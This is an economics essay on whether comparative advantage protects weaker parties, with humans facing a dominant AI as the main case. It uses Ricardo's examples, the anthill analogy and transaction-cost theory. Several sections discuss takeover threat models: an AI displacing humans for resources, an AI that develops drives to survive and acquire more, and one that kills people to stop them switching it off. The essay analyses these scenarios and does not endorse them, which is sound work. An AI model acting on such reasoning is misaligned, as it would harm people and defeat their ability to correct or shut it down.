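# Why gains from trade protect only parties a dominant agent bothers to engage

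## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

The principle of comparative advantage explains why two countries, firms or people can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo gave the principle its classical form in 1817, and economists still start from it when they explain why countries specialise.

A party has an *absolute advantage* in a good when it can make that good with fewer resources than the other party needs. The *opportunity cost* of a good is what the producer gives up to make one more unit of it, such as the cloth a worker could have made in the hours spent on wine. A party has a *comparative advantage* in a good when its opportunity cost for that good is lower than the other party's. Ricardo discovered that profitable trade depends on comparative advantage, so a country that is worse at making everything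 can still have something to sell.

Armstrong, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, noted that some people had taken comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AI systems, since even a system that outdid humans at every task would do better by trading with them than by leaving them alone. The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used the same principle to argue that most people might keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at everything.

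The proof behind both arguments is short enough to do by hand, and doing it makes plain how much it leaves out.

### Hotdogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In a country called Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours of labour and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, 10 hotdogs take 10 hours, and so do 15 buns. Freedonia is faster at both. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

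Working alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, which makes 26. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, which makes 50.

Now suppose Freedonia bakes 60 buns and sends half of them to Sylvania in return for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia spends 16 hours on the buns and 9 hours on the 15 hotdogs it still has to make, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania bakes no buns and spends 45 hours making 45 hotdogs. Both countries end up with the same meals as before, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five. Those six hours are the *gains from trade*, which are what the two parties together save by specialising and exchanging instead of producing alone.

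Freedonia gains by buying Sylvania's hotdogs, even though Sylvania needed 15 hours to make them and Freedonia could have made them in 9. Freedonia gives 30 buns in exchange, which take it 8 hours to make, so the trade saves it an hour.

The saving comes from the difference in opportunity costs. Freedonia needs 0.6 of an hour to make a hotdog and 4/15 of an hour to make a bun, so it gives up 0.6 ÷ (4/15) = 2.25 buns for each hotdog. Sylvania needs an hour for a hotdog and two-thirds of an hour for a bun, so it gives up only 1.5 buns. Sylvania therefore has the lower opportunity cost for hotdogs, even though it makes them more slowly. Freedonia has the lower opportunity cost for buns, since it gives up about 0.44 of a hotdog for each bun while Sylvania gives up about 0.67.

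Freedonia therefore gains whenever it gives fewer than 2.25 buns per hotdog, and Sylvania gains whenever it receives more than 1.5. Yudkowsky's swap uses a rate of 2. The table keeps Freedonia's shipment at 30 buns and varies the number of hotdogs Sylvania sends back.

| Hotdogs sent for 30 buns | Price of a hotdog | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 26 | 50 |
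| 20 | 1.5 buns | 22 | 50 |
| 18 | 1.67 buns | 23.2 | 48 |
| 15 | 2 buns | 25 | 45 |
| 13⅓ | 2.25 buns | 26 | 43⅓ |

At a price of 1.5 buns, Freedonia keeps the whole gain, and at 2.25, Sylvania does. At any price in between, both work less than they would alone. The proof doesn't determine where in that range the price will land, which depends on bargaining, on who else is selling and on how badly each side needs the deal. In May 2026 Econlib, an economics website, published an essay to reassure workers about AI. The essay concedes that although both sides benefit, how they divide the benefit is a separate matter.

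The gains also depend on the two ratios being different. Suppose Freedonia's engineers cut the time for 10 hotdogs from 6 hours to 4. Freedonia now gives up 1.5 buns for each hotdog it makes, the same as Sylvania, so there is no price at which both countries gain. Sylvania loses its export trade even though it makes hotdogs as well as before. (If the engineers cut the time further, trade becomes worthwhile again, with Freedonia selling hotdogs and Sylvania selling buns.) Smith writes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something, and he is right except in the unusual case of identical ratios. But when the ratios are very close, the advantage is worth very little.

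### England and Portugal

In the original example, from *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo (1817) supposed that a lot of cloth took 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a lot of wine took 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both. If each country makes one lot of each, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one lot of cloth for one of wine, each ends up with the same goods, but England uses only 200 men and Portugal 160. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two craftsmen, one of whom is 20 per cent better at making hats and 33 per cent better at making shoes. Both gain if the better craftsman makes only shoes and the other makes hats.

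Ricardo also noticed that a technical improvement could quickly end the trade. He imagined England finding a better way to make wine, so that importing it was no longer profitable. "No change whatever takes place in the circumstances of Portugal", he wrote, yet Portugal loses its wine exports.

In a less famous part of the passage, Ricardo asked why England should make any cloth at all, given that Portugal made it with less labour. His answer was that capital does not move easily between countries. He thought that owners held back because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving home. If capital moved as freely from England to Portugal as from London to Yorkshire, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would do best to have the wine and the cloth both made in Portugal, using English capital and labour moved there. So in Ricardo's account, the less productive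 country keeps its industry, and its place in the exchange, because the more productive country has limited capital and labour and more does not readily flow in.

Smith acknowledges that his argument about AI needs the same kind of friction, with scarce computing power in place of Freedonia's limited hours. In his example, a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's one-hour appointment, against $200 from a human doctor, but it could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000, so the human gets the appointment despite producing a fifth as much value there as the AI would. The post *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that people can run more copies of the AI and are constantly adding hardware. Smith replies that abundance also raises the value of AI's best uses, so there will always be a better use for the marginal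 machine. This seems correct as a point about opportunity cost, but it leaves open whether the human earns enough to live on. Smith also requires that the constraint bind AI and not humans. Computing power meets that condition, but energy and land don't, because people need them too.

### What has to be in place already

In the table above, a country gains from trade if it works fewer hours than in the row marked "no trade". Sherrinford examines this comparison in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. "Better off by trading" means better off than on one's own, which is the right comparison only if each party can stay on its own if it prefers. Each party must own itself and what it produces, and the other side must accept a refusal.

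Sherrinford illustrates this with a mirror-universe Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if there is no deal. For the Portuguese, that is death in this model, rather than the self-sufficiency of Ricardo's original. The dictator can still use comparative advantage to allocate both workforces efficiently, but whether this is good for the Portuguese depends on what the dictator wants.

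The hotdog figures show how much the assumption matters. Trade at Yudkowsky's price saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could instead make Sylvania work its usual 50 hours and hand over the 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, it would work no hours and save 26, minus the burden, counted in hours, of conquering Sylvania and keeping it working. Freedonia does better to conquer if that burden is below 25 hours and to trade if it is above. Which is true depends on armies, distance, law and conscience, not on productivity in hotdogs and buns.

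Comparative advantage does not apply when a conqueror takes everything from a party that had goods to sell, because the weaker party could not opt out. Sherrinford therefore does not count such a conquest as a failure of the theorem. This is a useful correction to a slight imprecision in Yudkowsky, who lists cases that Ricardo's law would not prevent without separating those where trade is a poor option from those where nobody had to offer it.

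Yudkowsky emphasizes another assumption, that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Every row of the table includes Sylvania's workers and their land, whatever Freedonia decides, and the calculation leaves out the question of whether keeping the workers there is the best use of the land. He concludes that comparative advantage could not have saved horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, and would not make a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task) leave the Earth its sunlight.

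The same assumption can also fail without violence. Sylvania can feed itself without trade, so any gains come on top of survival. A worker who owns no land and has only labour to sell must trade to survive, and the price of that labour can fall within the range where both sides benefit and still be too low to live on. The Econlib essay cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a worker's skills, so labour's share of income shrinks as computing gets cheaper. The essay argues that computing is unlikely to become cheap enough for this to be a disaster, because chips have physical limits and demand is rising. That may be right, but it is a forecast about hardware and does not follow from Ricardo's theorem. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* warns that people could keep a comparative advantage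 in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages, which would be fully consistent with the theorem.

The example also assumes that exchange takes no work. Nobody spends time finding a partner, learning the language, carting buns to the border or checking the hotdogs on arrival. Freedonia gains only one hour from trade, so one hour of such work would cancel the gain. A reader's comment under Sherrinford's post lists more textbook conditions, including zero transport costs, perfect information, goods that differ only in price, and no side effects on third parties. The reader admits that none of these ever holds perfectly. Countries trade anyway because the gains are usually large enough to make up for this. Unmet conditions are therefore not grounds for rejecting the result, but they can make it fail, and how likely that is depends on who the two parties are.

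### Gains, trade and safety

People often use "comparative advantage" to mean three claims at once: that gains from trade exist, that the parties trade, and that the weaker party is safe. Ricardo proved a version of the first.

Gains from trade can exist where nobody trades. If an ocean that no one had crossed separated Freedonia and Sylvania, trade could still save the six hours, but the two countries would go on working 26 and 50 hours. The proof assumes that the parties have already found each other and agreed on a price.

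Trade can also go on for a long time without making the weaker party safe. *Comparative advantage and AI* claimed that Europeans "didn't trade much with Native Americans", and a commenter replied that this was badly wrong. Colonists and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, shell beads called wampum were at times legal currency in Massachusetts, and settlers bought large tracts of land from native tribes. The author answered that the trade was minor next to the theft. Both could be right. On either account, people on both sides gained from trade for generations, and the weaker side still lost most of its land. Sherrinford grants that Ricardo's model predicts that Europeans could enrich themselves by trading peacefully and leaving the land alone. But they could become even richer by taking it, and a stronger group may stop respecting a weaker group's ownership when their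 relative strength changes.

Many weaker parties are safe without trade, either because no stronger party wants what they have or because a stronger party is fond of them.

Most people who apply the theorem to AI do not claim all of this at once, though their critics sometimes write as if they did. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he complained that readers thought he had guaranteed humans good jobs, when he had only called them possible. He now sees his argument as a case for laws limiting how much land and energy data centres may use. According to *Comparative advantage and AI*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and built a website illustrating comparative advantage between humans and AIs, did not think the principle was sufficient by itself. *AI alignment through comparative advantage* goes further and proposes the principle as a way to keep humanity alive alongside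 superintelligence, but it assumes a legal system in which AIs can own property, make contracts and sue.

That legal premise comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article with the most developed argument that gains from trade can make humans safer. It argues that if humans grant AIs basic private-law rights, the two sides can make many small, mutually beneficial deals. Because trade creates a great deal of value over time and violence destroys it, repeated dealing changes each side's best strategy from attack to peace. A co-author added in a forum discussion that there are no guarantees, since humans and AIs could run out of mutually beneficial trades, though he expected trade to remain worthwhile for substantially longer than most people assume.

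The argument is sensible for parties that can hurt each other or are both subject to a court. For a party without either protection, Armstrong's conclusion seems closer to the truth. He concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but adds no security for people who have none. "No security" is perhaps slightly too strong, because a stronger party that destroys its trading partner loses the gains from all future trade, which gives it some reason not to. In the hotdog example, the loss is one hour for each time the countries would have traded.

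A *dominant party* is an agent or group that can use what another party depends on without that party being able to stop it. It can trade with the weaker party, take its goods or force its labour, ignore it, or displace it by putting the land, energy or matter the weaker party lives on to another use. Freedonia works 26 hours if it ignores Sylvania and 25 if it trades. Taking could reduce that to zero, plus whatever effort and resources are needed to hold Sylvania down. The value of displacing Sylvania depends on what Freedonia could grow or build on Sylvania's land, which the example doesn't specify. Ricardo's proof shows that trading is better than ignoring, but it doesn't rank taking or displacing, because nobody in his model can do either.

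Taking from a weaker party and displacing it both leave it worse off, but only taking requires the stronger party to know what the weaker one produces. Freedonia has to know that Sylvania makes hotdogs in order to seize them, but it could dig a canal through Sylvania's fields without finding out what the people there produce.

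## The anthill under the highway

Arguments about AI often feature a builder who destroys an anthill to make way for a road, much as a canal builder might dig through someone's fields without learning who lives there. The builder has nothing against ants. This is *incidental displacement*, which means harming a party because it is in the way, without aiming to harm or rob it. The comparison began as a remark about aliens, and none of the people who made it famous was talking about trade, so it takes some work to see what it implies for a weaker party that hopes trade will protect it.

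### From aliens to AI

In *Hyperspace* (1994), the physicist Michio Kaku used ants to explain why no aliens have contacted us. In his version, which has no road, someone walking in a field comes across an ant colony. The walker's first impulse is to ignore the ants, or perhaps step on a few, rather than ask for their leader and offer them trinkets and technology. Kaku thought a civilisation a million years ahead of humanity would find people just as uninteresting. It would also have little use for Earth's natural resources, since it could find the same ones in many other star systems.

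The ant analogy included a highway by 2014, when Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox*, an essay on why humans see no sign of other civilisations, quoted Kaku asking whether ants in a forest could understand a ten-lane superhighway being built next to them, or the intentions of its builders. Centauri Dreams, a blog on interstellar travel whose author thinks a galaxy-wide civilisation would be blindingly obvious, reports Kaku's reply that ants beside a superhighway would not recognise it as alien technology. At most they would look for other, perhaps bigger, ants. In this version the road runs beside the anthill and harms no ants, and Kaku's point is about the limits of what ants can comprehend.

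In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking used an anthill to explain the risk from AI. A teacher had asked him about the popular fear of evil AI during a question session on Reddit, and he answered that the real risk was competence, not malice. A person running a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley the water will cover, "too bad for the ants". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told nearly the same story that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Hawking sat on the institute's advisory board, so either man could have got the story from the other.

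In a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argued that a slight divergence between human goals and those of far more competent machines could be enough to destroy humanity. People don't hate ants, he said, and sometimes take pains not to harm them, but when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as putting up a building, people annihilate them "without a qualm" (Harris, 2016, transcript on DigitalCast).

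Kaku used his highway to make the no-malice point as well as the one about comprehension. In a CNBC interview that reappears in *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?* (2016), he called it a reasonable idea that a self-aware internet might one day decide humans were in the way. Highway builders pave over an anthill, he said, and "it's not that you hate ants, they are just in the way". He expected this to become a serious question by the end of the century and thought it much too early to panic.

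Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, discussed the anthill comparison with the journalist Kara Swisher on a New York Times podcast. *Elon Musk Podcast*, a post by Tony on a university blog, describes the exchange. Swisher recalled that Musk had once told her AI would treat people like house cats, and had later compared them to anthills instead. Musk replied that he was only pointing out that AI does not need to hate people to destroy them, and that this was "a risk not a prediction".

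The anthill example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a dangerous AI would have to be evil. One road built over an anthill is enough to show that harm doesn't require hatred, since the builders don't hate ants. The example doesn't show how likely the harm is, and Musk was right to add his caveat.

### Three reasons to pave over the ants

For the no-malice point it makes no difference why the builders go ahead. For trade it makes a great deal of difference, and the story fits three explanations:

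- The builders never notice the ants.
- They notice, but making a deal with ants would cost more than the deal is worth.
- They could make a worthwhile deal, but the site is worth more to them than anything the ants offer.

The ants die under every explanation, so their deaths don't show which one is correct. We can tell the explanations apart by asking what would happen if the ants could talk, if surveying the ground were free, or if the builders could move the road cheaply.

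Suppose the colony could do $500 worth of work for the road's owner, but a deal would cost $100 to arrange and keeping the colony alive would require bending the road around it, at a cost of $200. The owner would come out $200 ahead by dealing.

If the builders never notice the ants, that $200 goes unclaimed. A free survey would fix this, but a cheaper bend wouldn't, because builders won't bend a road around something they don't know about. Speech would help only if the ants were loud enough for the builders to hear without listening for them.

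Now suppose the builders already know all about the colony, so a survey wouldn't help, but a deal costs $800 to arrange because someone has to work out how ants signal, learn what the colony wants and check that it does the work. The owner would lose $300 even before paying to move the road. There would be no deal even if bending the road were free, though a builder with no reason to prefer either route might spare the ants out of mild kindness. Speech would change the outcome if it brought the $800 down to $100. It might not bring it down that far, because ants that could talk but couldn't keep a promise would still need watching.

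In the final case, a deal again costs $100, but bending the highway costs $1 million because there is a cliff on one side and a river on the other. The ants are offering $400 after expenses, so the builders pave over the colony, even though they have found it and can talk to the ants. The colony survives only if the bend costs less than $400.

| Why the road goes over the ants | If the ants could talk | If surveying were free | If the road were cheap to move |
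|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed them | Helps only if they can attract attention | They make a deal | No change |
| A deal costs more than it is worth | They make a deal | No change | No deal, though a kind builder might move the road |
| The site is worth more than the ants' offer | No deal over the site, though they might bargain for time to leave | No change | They make a deal |

The table covers the obstacles one at a time, but real builders may face all of them, so that removing one only reveals the next. A free survey might find a colony that nobody can talk to, and a translator might then discover that the colony occupies the only flat ground for miles.

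The entry about time to leave is an exception. If the colony could talk, it could ask for a week's notice to carry its eggs somewhere else, instead of asking the builders to give up a $1 million saving. A week's delay might cost the builders very little. The bargain would be poor for the weaker party, which loses its ground, but it would let that party survive if it had somewhere else to go.

One reply to the anthill analogy is that humans, unlike ants, can talk. This assumes that the builders don't trade with the ants because of the cost of dealing with them. The AI researcher Katja Grace has made a serious case that communication is the main thing missing between people and ants. But her reply does not apply to a builder who never looks for a trade, or to one for whom the site's *displacement value* (the gain from using the ground, minus the cost of clearing it) exceeds what the ants can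 offer.

The well-known versions don't all describe the same obstacle. Kaku's walker in the field sees the ants perfectly well and finds nothing to discuss with them. He also has no use for the spot they live on, which is why most of them come to no harm. Harris's ants get in the way of a building. His remark that people step over ants on the pavement fits the idea that the value of the site decides the matter, since the same people spare the same insects when sparing them costs half a second. (Stepping over an ant is kindness, however, and the ant pays nothing for it.)

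Tegmark's version is the most informative because his builder discovers the anthill just before turning the water on. The dam is finished, so sparing the ants would leave a power plant idle. If he had found them during planning, a different valley might have served almost as well. The explanations are therefore not fully independent, because noticing the ants late makes the site harder to give up. A builder who would have dealt with the ants at the planning stage may have no reason to do so once the dam is built.

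Kaku asked whether ants could understand the highway builders' technology and intentions. Trade depends more on understanding the intentions. A farmer can sell hay to a racing stable without knowing how to ride, but does need to know that the stable wants hay. Similarly, ants that understood nothing about asphalt might still find a buyer for their work, but they would struggle if they had no idea what the builders wanted.

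Builders who survey a site for a particular species usually do so because the law requires it or because people are fond of the animal, not because they gain from trading with it.

The anthill analogy also leaves out the danger of *expropriation*, deliberately taking what another party holds, because ants own nothing a road builder would want to take. Wait But Why asks whether the conquistador Pizarro, on his way into Peru, stopped to communicate with an anthill or slowed his mission down to smash it, and suggests that the anthill was irrelevant to him. The Incas mattered to him because they had gold. In the same chapter as his ants, Kaku describes how some 400 Spaniards crushed an Aztec population of millions, looted its treasuries and sent its people to work in the mines. A weaker party that is noticeable and productive enough not to be ignored may be plundered instead. Kaku reports that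 the physicist Freeman Dyson, when asked whether humans would soon make contact with aliens, said he hoped not, and wondered whether the great distances between civilisations were a blessing.

### One anthill or all the ants

Construction destroys anthills all the time, but ants still live nearly everywhere people do. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a stronger party with a project may wipe out whoever is on the site. The larger claim that it would drive the weaker party extinct needs further argument.

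Hawking's wording makes it easy to confuse one anthill with ants in general. He asked that people not put humanity in the position of "those ants", meaning the ones in the valley. The flood is an extinction if humanity corresponds to that one anthill, but if humanity corresponds to ants in general, most survive. The better comparison depends on how large the project is relative to the weaker party's range. No dam floods every place where ants live, but nearly all humans live on one planet, and a builder whose project takes up that planet could do to them what the dam does to a single colony.

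Kaku's book describes a scale, devised by the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, on which a Type I civilisation controls the energy of a planet, a Type II civilisation that of its star and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy. Humanity is at Type 0. Kaku expected advanced aliens to leave Earth alone because they could get the same resources elsewhere. That seems reasonable for visitors who have crossed interstellar space and can choose among star systems. It is much less reassuring about a builder that starts out on Earth, because people are already using the land nearest to it.

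A builder would turn local destruction into extinction if it wanted all the ground. Road builders stop once the road is wide enough. Hawking gave a reason why an AI might not stop, though he was answering a different question. In the session that Tegmark reprinted, he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and said that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and to acquire more resources, since both would help with whatever goal it had. Humans could then lose the resources they depend on. This is a separate premise that the anthill story doesn't support. It is also weaker than the conclusion people sometimes draw from it. More resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI would have a reason to want more, but it might still leave some ground alone if clearing it would take more resources than it yielded.

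A builder could also harm everyone without wanting every field. Kaku describes Dyson's argument that, by the second law of thermodynamics, an advanced civilisation must give off enormous amounts of waste heat. Dyson was proposing a way to spot aliens from a distance. On a shared planet, enough heat would reach even people living far from the construction site, and having time to move would not help them.

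In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects a smarter and uncaring entity to work out how to kill humanity quickly and reliably, and then to do it. The entity would bear people no more malice than road builders bear ants, but it would kill humans deliberately. Road builders don't hunt down the ants in the next valley, because those ants can't interfere with the road. People might be able to interfere with an AI, for example by switching it off or building a rival. That would give humans more to bargain with than ants have, but it would also give the AI a reason to kill them.

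## What it costs to notice and deal with a weaker party

A road builder who could gain $200 by trading with a colony of ants still has to find the colony and arrange the trade. Ricardo's proof assumes both steps have been done. A stronger party that expects these steps to cost more than the trade is worth has no reason to take them.

*Engagement* means noticing a party, communicating with it and treating it as someone to make a deal with. The *noticing cost*, N, is the stronger party's cost of finding out whether a workable deal exists. The *dealing cost*, C, is its cost of communicating, reaching an agreement, and then monitoring and enforcing it. Together these are its *transaction costs*. The *gross gain*, G, is what the deal is worth to the stronger party before subtracting these costs.

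The stronger party has to pay N before it knows whether there is anything to find. Let p be the chance that looking reveals a workable deal. If it does, the stronger party pays C and collects G. If it doesn't, the stronger party has spent N for nothing. Looking is therefore worth p(G − C) on average, and a party that cares only about its own gain will engage only if

p(G − C) > N

This inequality combines ideas that several economists developed separately, and none of them wrote it in this form.

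For the ant colony, G is $300, which is the $500 of work less the $200 cost of bending the road, and C is $100. If only one colony in a thousand can do such work, p is 0.001, and surveying a colony is worth 0.001 × $200, or 20 cents. A survey costs more than that, so a sensible builder who knows the odds won't look, and will sometimes pave over a colony that would have been worth $200 to deal with. For a builder who has already found such a colony, N is zero and p is 1, so the condition becomes G > C.

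Like Ricardo's proof, the condition compares dealing with a party only with ignoring it.

### Looking for a partner

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, complained that economists mostly assumed buyers and sellers already knew what they needed to know. He gave the example of someone trying to sell a used car by approaching families at random. Fewer than one family in a hundred would consider buying even a popular model in the next month, so finding each real prospect costs more than a hundred times as much as a single enquiry. Under Stigler's rule, the cost of finding a prospect is the cost of one enquiry divided by the fraction of people who might deal.

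The same division turns the engagement condition into

G > C + N/p

where N/p is the average cost of finding one workable deal. If surveying a colony costs $1 and one in a thousand is useful, finding a useful colony costs $1,000.

Treating p as a fraction makes sense when there are many candidates. With only one, p is the stronger party's estimate of its chances, which may be wrong.

Stigler also showed why buyers stop looking while good offers remain. Suppose half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller can expect to pay $2.50. Asking two brings the expected lowest price to $2.25, and asking three brings it to $2.125. If each enquiry costs 20 cents and the buyer wants one unit, it is worth asking a second seller but not a third. Many sellers asking $2 may never hear from this buyer. Someone who wanted a thousand units would ask more sellers, because the saving applies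 to every unit.

For Stigler, the main cost of search was the time it took to approach sellers. Later economists added the effort of taking in information that is already at hand. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims 2003) models decision-makers who can act on what they observe only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity. The channel carries a limited amount of information in a given time, so they have to choose what to pay attention to. The model does not assume that the limit is a human one. A superintelligence would presumably have a channel with much greater capacity, but it would also have many more things to look at.

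The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. In one version, a good applicant is worth half a unit more than the employer's outside option and a bad one half a unit less. The employer can study the applicant as closely as it likes, but any reduction in its uncertainty takes effort, which counts against its payoff. If the applicant has less than about a one in ten chance of being good, which puts their expected value more than about 0.4 below the outside option, the employer rejects them without looking at all.

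The cutoff depends on how much is at stake. Let S be what the employer gains by hiring a good applicant and loses by hiring a bad one, and let λ be the price of a unit of information. From the review's conditions for the best strategy, one can work out that the employer rejects without looking when the chance of a good applicant is below

1 / (1 + e^(S/λ))

If S equals λ, the cutoff is about 27 per cent. If S is five times λ, the cutoff is below 1 per cent, so the employer examines even nearly hopeless applicants. Doubling both S and λ does not change the cutoff.

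Being good doesn't help an applicant below the cutoff, because the employer never sees the evidence, so a mistaken low opinion can last. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that wrong initial beliefs may do extra harm in these models because they also misdirect attention. They think the theory fits best where people make the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as a manager reading hundreds of CVs, and less well where a decision is new and quick. They also repeat an example from Sims of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well, an expense that thinking harder doesn't reduce.

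An AI that people built and trained on human writing would already know that people exist, so in one sense it has already incurred N. It might still not know which of several billion people could do a particular job on better terms than its other options. This is much like the problem of someone selling a used car, who knows that buyers exist but has to find one who will offer a good price.

A weaker party can also pay to make itself easier to find. Stigler reckoned that a $5 newspaper advertisement might reach 25,000 readers. He also described how medieval markets brought buyers and sellers together by banning trade in certain goods nearby or on other days. Advertising shifts only part of N onto the weaker party, because the stronger party still has to read the advertisements. Stigler estimated that a typical household bought several hundred different items a month, and keeping up with the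 current prices of all of them would have cost it far too much.

### From meeting to agreement

Once two parties have found each other, they still have to make a deal and keep it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) explained that using prices to coordinate exchange has costs. People have to discover what the prices are, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they receive and settle disputes. If this costs more than the exchange would bring, Coase said, the exchange doesn't take place and the extra production from specialising is lost.

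Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, endorsed the economist Carl Dahlman's grouping of these costs into "search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, policing and enforcement costs". The first pair roughly corresponds to N and the rest to C. Coase also criticized textbook stories about two people exchanging nuts for apples on the edge of a forest. He wrote that they show why there is a gain from trade, but not how much trade there will be.

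Coase used transaction costs mainly to explain firms. When a contract for every task would be too expensive, an owner hires people and gives them instructions instead. So a stronger party facing high transaction costs has alternatives to walking away. Coase described the government as a kind of super-firm that can conscript people or seize property, and remarked that such methods "save a lot of trouble (for those doing the organizing)". If a dominant party reasoned the same way, high transaction costs would give it a reason to stop asking for consent.

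*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) explains why some deals cost much more than others. People try to be rational but can't foresee or calculate everything, so every complex contract has gaps. When something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, one side may stop cooperating. This matters little for standard goods, because the buyer can go to another seller, but it matters a lot once the two sides have made investments that are useful only to each other. Williamson argued that such dealings tend to move inside a single firm. If Freedonia closed half its hotdog kitchens because Sylvania had promised to supply 15 hotdogs, a missed delivery would leave people hungry, so Freedonia would want guarantees, which someone would have to write and enforce.

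Williamson also warned that economists could explain anything after the fact by citing some transaction cost. "The builder didn't deal with the ants because it was too expensive" is such an explanation unless someone can independently say what the deal would have cost. He insisted on comparison too, because a large cost doesn't explain a choice if the alternatives cost just as much. An AI choosing whether to hire a person would have to compare the trouble of dealing with that person against the trouble of coordinating another copy of itself or doing the job directly.

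The essay *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) compares working out an answer with fetching one. Working it out takes computing power. Fetching it means searching what a civilisation already knows, perhaps adapting the answer to the new problem, and then absorbing it, so even a free answer takes resources to use.

### Freedonia's paperwork

At Yudkowsky's exchange rate of 15 hotdogs for 30 buns, Freedonia's gain from trade (G) is one hour of labor, so the trade isn't worthwhile if Freedonia spends more than an hour carting the buns and checking the hotdogs.

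Sylvania saves five hours on those terms, so it could offer more hotdogs and still gain. Each extra hotdog takes Sylvania an hour to make and saves Freedonia 0.6 of an hour. If Sylvania sends h hotdogs for the 30 buns, Freedonia gains 0.6h − 8 hours, before subtracting the time it spends dealing with Sylvania, and Sylvania gains 20 − h hours.

| Freedonia's dealing cost | Hotdogs at which Freedonia breaks even | Hours Sylvania saves at that price |
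|---|---|---|
| None | 13⅓ | 6⅔ |
| 1 hour | 15 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 16⅔ | 3⅓ |
| 3 hours | 18⅓ | 1⅔ |
| 4 hours | 20 | 0 |
| More than 4 hours | More than 20 | None, since Sylvania does better alone |

Freedonia can gain at most 4 hours from the trade, when Sylvania sends 20 hotdogs and keeps none of the gain. If dealing with Sylvania takes Freedonia more than 4 hours, no exchange rate makes the trade worthwhile for it. A bigger shipment would spread that time over more goods, but Sylvania wants only 30 buns.

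It also matters who does the work. Suppose the Sylvanians do all the carting and checking, and Freedonia trusts the results. Trade can then benefit both sides as long as this work takes less than 6⅔ hours, because Sylvania can save almost that much time when it sends only a little over 13⅓ hotdogs. If Freedonia does the work, the limit is 4 hours. Exporters who learn their customers' language and print labels in it are taking on this kind of work.

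Noticing costs are harder for Sylvania to cover. Suppose the two countries haven't met, and a voyage that takes Freedonia 15 hours has a one in ten chance of finding a partner like Sylvania. Each exchange then takes Freedonia another hour of dealing. Even at Sylvania's best price, each exchange adds only 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 of an hour to the voyage's expected value, so Freedonia must expect more than 50 exchanges for the voyage to be worthwhile. Sylvania can't tempt Freedonia with a better offer, because Freedonia doesn't know Sylvania is there. Once the ship has arrived, the 15 hours are already spent, so Sylvania could hold out for a price just good enough to keep Freedonia from going home. If Freedonia foresaw this, it would have even less reason to send the ship.

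### A partner a thousand times slower

Some critics argue that a superintelligence might use more resources to send a request to slow-thinking humans and process the reply than to do the task itself, especially if some of its processes had to sit idle while it waited. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* lists transaction costs among the things that the case for continued human employment seems to ignore, along with limits on how far people can adapt and the likelihood that they will use valuable inputs less efficiently.

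An AI could think much faster than the people it deals with. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast, waiting one minute for a person's reply would be like a person waiting almost 17 hours. If the person sleeps on it for eight hours, the wait would be like eleven months.

Waiting for a slower party is costly only if resources stand idle or if the answer is worth less when it comes late. In Noah Smith's example, an hour of computing power is worth $2,000 in engineering, and a human doctor's one-hour appointment is worth $200. If the machine stands idle during the appointment, its owner gives up $2,000 to get $200. If the machine does engineering in the meantime and stops only to brief the doctor and check the notes, the owner can still gain as long as those tasks take less than six minutes, the time the machine needs to produce $200. If the doctor charges $100, the limit is three minutes.

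A machine running at 1,000 times human speed could do 100 hours' worth of a person's checking in six minutes, provided the checking doesn't have to go at the doctor's pace.

The human gets the appointment because the machine's time is so valuable, but that also makes each minute spent dealing with the human more expensive. If the machine could earn $20,000 an hour elsewhere and the appointment was still worth $200, the limit on how long it could deal with the human before losing money would fall from six minutes to 36 seconds.

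An AI could use fewer resources to deal with people by having a small program that needs little computing power talk to them, rather than using its most valuable machine. It would then give up whatever else the small program could have done in that time, plus the resources it used to check that the program was doing its job.

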